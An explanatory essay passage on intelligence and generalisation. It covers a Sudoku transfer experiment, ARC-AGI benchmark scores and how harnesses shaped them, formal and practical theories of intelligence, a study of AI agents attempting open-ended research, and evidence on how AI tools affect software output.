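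They trained small neural networks, with just over a million parameters, on 500 worlds with 2,000 puzzles each. Some networks got a symbolic description of the extra rules with each puzzle, some got two solved puzzles from the same world, and some got neither. There were four levels of novelty:

- L0: a new puzzle from a familiar world.
- L1: a new combination of familiar rules.
- L2: familiar rules that had never occurred together in training.
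- L3: a rule that had never occurred in training, although its parts had.

At L3, for example, a network might have trained on differences of 1 and 2 between rows 1 and 6, and on a difference of 3 between other rows, but not on a difference of 3 between rows 1 and 6. Gangloff and Hůla also separated new rules in which every pair of parts had appeared together in training from those in which at least one pair had not. In the hardest condition, training included links between rows but none between columns, and the test required links between columns.

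The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which all 36 cells were right, averaged over four training runs.

| Level of novelty | No rule information | Description | Two solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| L1 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| L2 | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| L3, parts met in pairs | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| L3, some parts never met together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

The networks without rule information score above 50 per cent because the numbers already on the grid often reveal the solution. The other scores are evidence of transfer only to the extent that they exceed this baseline.

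New combinations caused almost no difficulty, but new pairings caused a great deal. In the hardest condition, networks given a correct description of the rules did worse than networks given none. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that a network always given a reliable description does not learn to work out the rules from the grid, so it cannot do so when the description contains an unfamiliar pairing. To test this, they blanked out the description for half of the training puzzles. The score in the hardest condition rose from 34.6 to 58.8 per cent, while the score on new combinations fell by about 2 points.

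They also varied how often the two groups of rules behind the L2 test appeared together in training. As the share of mixed worlds rose, both kinds of network approached their L1 scores. The description started 15 points behind the solved puzzles but overtook them once about a fifth of the training worlds were mixed. The test worlds stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the training.

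This is cleaner evidence than studies of schoolchildren can provide, and it counts against a simple version of Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements. The networks had been trained on every element of the new rules, but they also needed training on the elements in combination. In Ben-David's terms, familiar parts do not make D small if their combination is far from anything in the training data. However, Gangloff and Hůla tested only one type of small network on one family of puzzles, and did not test large language models.

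### The ARC tests

Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the first two versions. A task usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to construct the matching second grid. In a simple case, the first grid might contain several shapes and the second only the largest. Every task has a different rule, so that nobody can prepare for it.

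Two people tried the private tasks of the original test, ARC-AGI-1, and solved 97 and 98 per cent of them. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, requires several steps of reasoning, and people need about 300 seconds per task, up from 30. At least two members of the public solved each of its tasks, so the tasks are possible for people without training, although a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

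The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on another set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Progress was faster on ARC-AGI-2, where OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025 and its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

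### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 short games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers tried to make the games differ from one another and from existing video games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a check that resembles Kolmogorov complexity. If two games each need a 1,000-line program to solve, but a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer can solve both, the games are probably too similar.

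Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. If the baseline is h and an AI system takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = [min(1.15, h/a)]².

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent for the level. (The paper gives the maximum as 115 per cent, but squaring 1.15 gives 132.) Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A system that matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and gets stuck on level 4 scores (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15 per cent. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so speed on early levels cannot make up for failing later ones.

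This makes the percentages easy to misread. People can solve every game in the sense that at least two people solved each one, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. A system that matched people on the first level of every five-level game but solved no later levels would score 6.7 per cent.

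When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, so it had made little progress even on the deliberately easy opening levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent on 24 July.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games, depending on the software that connected it to them. The table shows all its results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

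| Reasoning effort | Standard software | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 99.9 per cent figure is the best of six results, but the other five are close to it. Later models have almost no room to improve in that column.

### Help from the surrounding software

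A *harness* is the software that passes a game's state to a model and carries out the model's replies. It also determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize uses a Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the record when it gets too long.

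OpenAI had examined this difference with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record instead raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the model's output to about a sixth.

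The effect is even larger for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The article also criticises a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the two models used different harnesses.

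But software explains only part of the progress, and the model itself must also have improved a great deal. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra. With retained reasoning and summaries, it rose from 38.3 to 99.9 per cent, even though Sol had played the easier public games and Astra the private ones.

A model's score can also depend on what the software around it contributes. A team at Duke University wrote a harness for ARC-AGI-3 after seeing three of the public games. In a variant of another game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent. In yet another, the model scored 0 with or without it. These results probably depended heavily on the designers' ideas about the games, which suited some games and not others. OpenAI's adapter preserves what the model has already worked out and adds no strategy. Chollet makes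 a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ruling out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but accepting general settings available to all customers.

The adapter is the fairer condition for comparing models with people, because the human testers kept their memories between moves. For comparing models with each other, the Standard harness has the advantage of treating them alike, though it may suit some better than others.

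### Practice on similar puzzles

Keeping a test private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, check the solutions by computer and train on the successful reasoning. If the practice puzzles cover the range of possible puzzles densely enough, very little in the test will be new to the model. This method is a more sophisticated version of Chollet's table of game positions.

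Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened with the first two ARC tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Their evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files represent colours by numbers, and the test instructions did not list which colour each number stood for. The model still wrote, correctly, in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, so ARC tasks were evidently well represented in its training data. But knowing the colour code does not solve a puzzle, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much the exposure helped.

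A preference for simplicity can be enough to solve some puzzles without practice on others. A program called CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters, starts from random values for each puzzle and looks for a short description of that puzzle's examples. It solves 20 per cent of one set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, far fewer than the best models solve.

The private games of ARC-AGI-3 were designed to differ from the public ones, so training on imitations of the public games should help less. It could still help with exploring, keeping track of objects and guessing goals, which all the games require. The low scores in March suggest that skill at ARC-AGI-2 had not simply carried over, though part of the failure may have come from a harness that discarded the models' reasoning. The published results do not show how many similar games Astra had encountered before September.

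*ARC-AGI-3* goes further and argues that the reasoning of AI models depends on knowledge of the field, whereas human reasoning does not. This overstates the contrast, because human reasoning also depends on familiar material, even if less so. Most people fail Wason's puzzle when it uses letters and numbers but solve it when it uses drinks and ages, and the market children could multiply prices better than bare numbers.

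### Evidence of broader generalisation

The best evidence that Astra generalises more broadly than earlier models is how few actions it needed. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels and averaged 51.7 per cent fewer per level. Once a model has worked out how a game works, it usually finishes about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they eventually won. Blind trial and error cannot explain this efficiency, because the designers aimed to exclude all levels, apart from some opening ones, that random play would beat more than once in 10,000 attempts.

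Astra's notes also suggest that it worked out rules for individual games. It invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and its planned moves. In one game, it recorded that it should extend one mechanism to a length of 3 and then retract another to 2. Richens's theorem cannot establish that Astra has an accurate model of these games, because nobody has tested it on every goal in them. The notes are more direct evidence of such a model, at least for the parts of a game that they describe.

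The action score leaves out the cost of computing, since a model can consider many possible moves before making one and only the move counts. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 for each they completed. Chollet's formula also ignores computing costs, so this expense doesn't count against calling Astra efficient in his sense. The action score also omits relevant experience from before the test, which is a more serious problem because Chollet's formula includes it.

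ARC Prize calls the results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Within those limits, a rise from under 1 to 62.7 per cent in six months on the Standard harness is strong evidence that models can now cope with a wider range of unfamiliar games. It is weaker evidence about how unfamiliar the games were. In the Sudoku experiment, the networks given a description solved 98.5 per cent of the puzzles when familiar rules were combined in a new way, but 34.6 per cent when a rule involved unfamiliar pairings. Without knowing Astra's training data, outsiders cannot tell which kind of puzzle its games resemble. A developer could find out by withholding one kind of game from training, as Gangloff and Hůla withheld links between columns,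 and then testing the model on it.

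## What general theories leave out of practical smartness

*Practical smartness* is the ability to get things done in real settings, where goals are often unclear and information and time are limited. The games that Astra completed pause until the player moves, but in most work the situation keeps changing while someone decides what to do. General theories of intelligence are a poor guide to who or what has practical smartness, because they leave out much of what practical success depends on.

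### The cost of thinking

Universal intelligence does not account for how much computation an agent needs. No computer can run the ideal agent, AIXI. Its planning would be impractical even if the weights of all the environments were known. Suppose that in each cycle an agent chooses between two actions and then receives one of two observations. Over 50 cycles there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

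Marcus Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle. It searches only programs of up to l bits and gives each a time limit of t steps per cycle. But it needs roughly t × 2^l steps to choose a single action, so it is far too slow to run even with a limit of 100 bits.

The alignment researcher David Dalrymple, whom AISafety.info quotes, draws a related lesson from the no-free-lunch theorems. He argues that judging methods by their worst case makes the problem too easy, because brute force is already optimal. For example, a lock with 10,000 combinations takes at most 10,000 attempts to open by brute force, and no cleverer method can guarantee fewer, because the right combination could always be the last one it tries. But brute force is no help with a 20-digit lock, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion attempts a second. Dalrymple concludes that researchers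 have to study how methods do on average, which is harder. Similarly, Solomonoff's method of prediction is easy to state but impossible to run. Noughts and crosses is at the other extreme, trivial because it is so specialised, and the hardest problems lie in between.

Defenders of universal intelligence can accept all this. Legg and Hutter deliberately left out the computing resources an agent uses, and their example of the rat that thinks as well as a person is a fair defence of that choice. But in their formal model, unlike in a hospital or on a battlefield, the environment does not change while the agent is deciding, so an agent that takes a year over each decision can score as highly as one that takes a second.

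### Intelligence with limited resources

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes two definitions that do take limits into account. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum define it as the power to find an adequate solution quickly in what looks like an immense range of possibilities.

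Yudkowsky's own phrase is "efficient cross-domain optimization". He measures optimisation power by how small a target a process can hit. In bits, this is

log₂(1/q),

where q is the proportion of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 therefore takes 10 bits. According to *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, which summarises his post of October 2008, one gets from optimisation power to intelligence by dividing by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into making the system.

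Dividing the bits achieved by the resources used gives strange results. Someone who picks one option at random achieves about 1.4 bits on average, while someone who tries a million random options and keeps the best achieves about 21. Per attempt, the first person is far more efficient. It makes more sense to give competitors the same budget and compare their results, although the winner may depend on the budget. One engineer may have the better design after an hour and another after a month.

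Since the 1990s, the computer scientist Pei Wang has defined intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system must have finite computing power, work in real time, with new tasks arriving at any moment, and be open to tasks that its designers did not foresee. AIXI would not need intelligence under this definition, because it has unlimited computing power.

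Wang's own reasoning system, NARS, attaches two numbers to every belief:

frequency = w⁺/w and confidence = w/(w + 1),

where w is the amount of evidence and w⁺ is the amount in the belief's favour. If three of four swans were white, the belief that swans are white has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. If 30 of 40 were white, the frequency is the same but the confidence is about 0.98. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change a belief. When time is short, NARS uses only some of its relevant beliefs and gives the best answer it has found so far.

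Legg and Hutter's argument about the rat also counts against Wang's definition. A system with all the computing power and knowledge it could ever need would solve more problems but, by his definition, would no longer show intelligence. Wang can reply that no real system ever has that much. His definition describes the conditions of practical work much better than Legg and Hutter's does, but it includes no formula for ranking systems.

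### One power or thousands of small advantages

A shortage of time matters less to someone who already knows what to do. The economist Robin Hanson thinks ability consists mostly of such knowledge. He debated the point with Yudkowsky on their blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both debates. They mainly argued about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. That depends partly on whether a few insights into thinking in general could make a mind better at nearly everything.

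Hanson compares intelligence to "betterness". New York may be a better city than others, but no single part makes it better, because its advantages are thousands of little things. Yudkowsky replies that intelligence is more like a car, whose particular design explains why it moves without any appeal to a mysterious "forwardness".

Hanson's main historical example is Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for building computers. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding within a few years, and his tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. If a few key insights were enough, the team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else. Hanson concludes that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually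 come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart improved only a small part of intellectual work. If a tool improves a task by 50 per cent, and that task accounts for 5 per cent of a team's performance, the team gains 2.5 per cent. If the task accounts for half, the team gains 25 per cent. Engelbart made it easier to copy and paste, but he couldn't change the processes in the brain that produce good sentences and arguments.

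As evidence that such processes matter, Yudkowsky contrasts evolution with engineers. Natural selection takes hundreds of generations to do anything, while a programmer can design something with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He also cites *g* and human dominance over chimpanzees. Hanson replies that mental abilities could correlate for other reasons, such as clever people tending to have children with one another. He attributes human dominance to culture, since language let people accumulate discoveries that would otherwise have died with their discoverers.

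Yudkowsky also notes that chimpanzees cannot become scientists in human society. Hanson attributes this to most animals refusing to take orders, even when they are clever enough to understand them. This explanation is less convincing, because chimpanzees raised and taught by people from infancy have learned only fragments of language, and disobedience hardly accounts for that.

Hanson's best support within AI comes from Lenat, who built Eurisko, a program whose design Yudkowsky admired. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. He then spent decades entering everyday facts into another system, Cyc. Hanson admitted in 2011 that Cyc knew a great deal but still did not learn fast.

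Today's language models support part of each view. They depend on an enormous amount of knowledge, as Hanson expected. But they get it through a fairly simple learning method that works on nearly any text, whereas Cyc's engineers had to enter facts by hand. A general learning method may be compact and still be useless until it has learned a great many specifics.

### Knowledge outside the head

Much of what people know also comes from others. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* observes that people would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a complicated program picked at random, and that people with computers or in organisations come closer to general intelligence than individuals do. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) argues that even an individual's intelligence depends on institutions, incentives and the transmission of knowledge. He draws on the anthropologist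 Joseph Henrich, who regards a society's "collective brain" as the real unit of human intelligence.

One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died of malnutrition in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate some of the same food as the Aboriginal people who lived there, including a fern called nardoo. But the explorers did not know how to prepare nardoo safely, and they had no time to work out a method that the local people had inherited. No measure of the explorers' general ability would have predicted that they would cope so much worse than the local people.

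Examples like this one do not establish Bakshi's conclusion that no single advance in AI design can produce AGI. A machine that learns from books and web pages inherits much of what institutions have produced, though it may miss whatever people pass on only by demonstration.

Chollet made a stronger version of the argument in a 2017 essay, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", two years before he proposed his measure. He wrote that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, and that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not make a factory more productive. People with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve anything exceptional, which he took as a sign that their circumstances hold them back. He also cited the no-free-lunch theorems and argued that we can understand intelligence only in relation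 to particular problems.

Yudkowsky replied in the same year that the structure of the real world lets one kind of mind handle many different problems. Human brains evolved among people who made stone tools, and the same kind of brain later got people to the Moon. Comparing people with high and average IQs also provides only weak evidence about much better brains, because all human brains have nearly the same design.

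Practical smartness depends on both the brain and its surroundings. A child who grew up without human contact would not learn to read, and neither does a chimpanzee that grows up in a human home. Improving one part of a system may also achieve little if other parts limit it, as when a factory speeds up its conveyor belt but the rest of the factory is already at full capacity. Whether a society with a new kind of mind in it would face the same limit depends on how much of its work needs better thinking and how much needs materials, experiments or other people's consent.

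Chollet's later measure has a different problem because it never counts knowledge in a system's favour. That makes sense for measuring the ability to learn, but a patient choosing a surgeon would prefer thirty years of experience to a talent for learning new skills. Chollet would probably agree, but that makes his measure the wrong guide for someone who needs a task done soon.

### Tacit knowledge

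The psychologist Robert Sternberg has raised a similar complaint about *g*. He argues that success at work depends on a separate *practical intelligence*, which IQ tests hardly measure. It consists largely of tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience without being taught. In the 1980s he and Richard Wagner began to test this by describing a situation at work, such as having too many tasks for one day, and asking people to rate several possible responses. People scored well if their ratings were close to those of experts.

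In a 1990 study of 45 managers on a leadership course, tacit knowledge scores correlated at 0.61 with performance in a simulated management task, compared with 0.38 for IQ scores. The two scores had little correlation with each other. In an earlier study of fewer than 30 bank managers, tacit knowledge scores correlated at 0.48 with performance-based pay rises.

Linda Gottfredson criticised this research in a long 2003 review, objecting that it consisted of a few small studies of highly selected people and that Sternberg had ignored a much larger body of evidence that *g* predicts performance at work. Her point about size is strong, because with only 45 managers the gap between 0.61 and 0.38 could be due to chance. Selection matters too, because it lowers correlations. If IQ had a correlation of 0.5 with performance in the whole population, the correlation would be only about 0.28 in a group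 whose IQs were half as spread out. Managers have usually been through many years of education and several rounds of hiring, which narrows the range of their IQs.

But estimates of how well *g* predicts job performance have also come down. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51, after correcting for selection and unreliable measurement. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that these corrections were too large, and reduced the figure to 0.31, which means general ability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in performance. Much of the rest may reflect luck, effort or personality rather than practical intelligence.

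In a more striking case, reported in 1986, Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker studied 30 men who regularly went to horse races. Fourteen were experts at predicting the odds on each horse at the start of a race, and the other sixteen were much worse. Both groups had an average IQ of about 100. The experts combined as many as seven factors, so that the importance of a fast time, for example, depended on the track and on the other horses. IQ correlated at about −0.07 with the measure of skill.

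The study shows that people of average IQ can learn to reason in very complex ways about something they know well. It is weaker evidence that IQ makes no difference. With 30 people, a correlation of −0.07 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.42 to 0.30, and all of the men were regulars. If cleverer people learn to read a racing form in two years and others in ten, a study of men with many years at the races would not show the difference.

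Defenders of *g* also explain tacit knowledge in general this way. They say that *g* affects how quickly people learn a job, and that what they have learned affects how well they do it. If so, tacit knowledge is partly a result of *g*. But IQ is still a poor substitute for finding out what someone can do, as it was with the children who could calculate in a market but not on paper.

Machines may also acquire experience more easily than people do. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on human experts and emphasises two parts of their skill: recognising patterns and mentally simulating what will happen next. It argues that AI could substantially improve on people in both, despite limits on how far anyone can predict the future.

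### Choosing goals and framing problems

In every formal measure, someone has chosen the goal before the agent starts. Legg and Hutter's environments provide rewards, so the LessWrong Wiki describes their ideal agent as having a built-in utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. Yudkowsky's measure also needs a ranking of outcomes. Chollet's tasks come with a scoring method, and IQ test questions have right answers. Even in ARC-AGI-3, a designer has decided what counts as winning.

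People at work often have to decide what the problem is. If a café is losing customers, the owner could treat this as a problem with the prices, the coffee, the opening hours or the location. A consultant who calculates the ideal price for a cup of coffee has solved a difficult, well-defined problem, but the calculation will not help if the café is losing customers because the nearest office has closed.

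Defenders of the formal measures can reasonably reply that we could reward the agent for the café's profit over five years and let it choose its own smaller problems along the way. An agent that frames problems badly will earn less, so its score will reflect how well it frames them. This works when someone can state the wider goal, but it doesn't help the owner decide whether to keep the café or become a teacher. A single profit figure after five years also gives a learner very little information about which of its many decisions were mistakes. The formal theories can therefore reward good framing, but they don't explain how anyone does it.

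### AI agents as researchers

Research is a good test of this ability because a scientist has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table have changed so much that a model's predictions are no longer reliable. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors knew the questions well enough to judge the results in detail.

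The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate credits for experiments, and full access to a computer and the internet. They reviewed the literature, did all the engineering, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

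The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and the original authors recognised some of their own early approaches among them. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets, dropped them after weak negative results and settled for something less interesting. In the study of personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other study, the agent discarded six approaches in the first fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. It then changed its goal and argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

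The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Across fifteen rounds, the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, but never started over. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw much the same failures. That agent did find a suitable set of real data, but it made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all the money in just over two days.

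Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. They had spent months on their research, while the agents had days and had to submit a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing. Several of the researchers who ran the study were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they acknowledge could have influenced them. Neither model is the newest from its company. Still, the first two agents had money left over and their engineering succeeded, so it is unlikely that they failed mainly for lack of resources, or for lack of technical skill. They lacked something closer to judgement about which results were worth having and when to abandon an approach.

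### More code but few more releases

Most working programmers use AI for parts of a job and do the rest themselves. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated output of developers using all the tools together, as a multiple of output without them.

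| Stage of work | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, Eastwood explains that the figure for releases excludes the most autonomous tools because they cannot release software themselves.

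Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly AI's output substitutes for human effort at later stages. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A simple formula with this elasticity is

Y = [½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3),

where Y is finished output, A is the code that AI helps to produce and H is human effort on everything else. All three start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.24. If A becomes infinite, Y rises to 1.26. (The equal weights are chosen for illustration, and the economists' full model has several stages.)

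Finished software also needs users. The number of new apps rose in three of four large app marketplaces and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or people take a long time to discover and adopt good ones. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison is observational, so some developers may have adopted AI just as they were about to write more code. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their activity over the previous twelve weeks. Such timing also would not easily explain why the effect shrinks so steadily from one stage to the next.

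### Weak ability or a bottleneck elsewhere

The small rise in releases doesn't show that AI lacks general ability, because releases also depend on how long review takes. A brilliant human programmer who wrote code 2.8 times as fast would also have to wait for colleagues to review it. If a new version takes four days to write and six to review and release, even instant coding only cuts the total from ten days to six.

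A bottleneck can also be a symptom of weak ability. Suppose the AI writes code instantly but makes so many subtle mistakes that people need nine days to review and release it. The AI's mistakes then cause most of the delay, even though it occurs while people are working. Release statistics cannot distinguish this from a delay caused by slow approvals. Both may be common, since Demirer told Eastwood that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI does badly, and he also recommends using AI to reduce the red tape around approvals.

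One way to separate them is to keep the surroundings the same and change the worker. Researchers could give reviewers code from AI and from expert programmers without saying which was which, then record how long each piece took to approve and how often it later failed. If both took equally long, the review process would be the cause. The research agents were closer to such a test because they didn't need a colleague's approval to run their next experiment. They could have started again at any time but did not, so most of that failure was due to the agents or the software that ran them.
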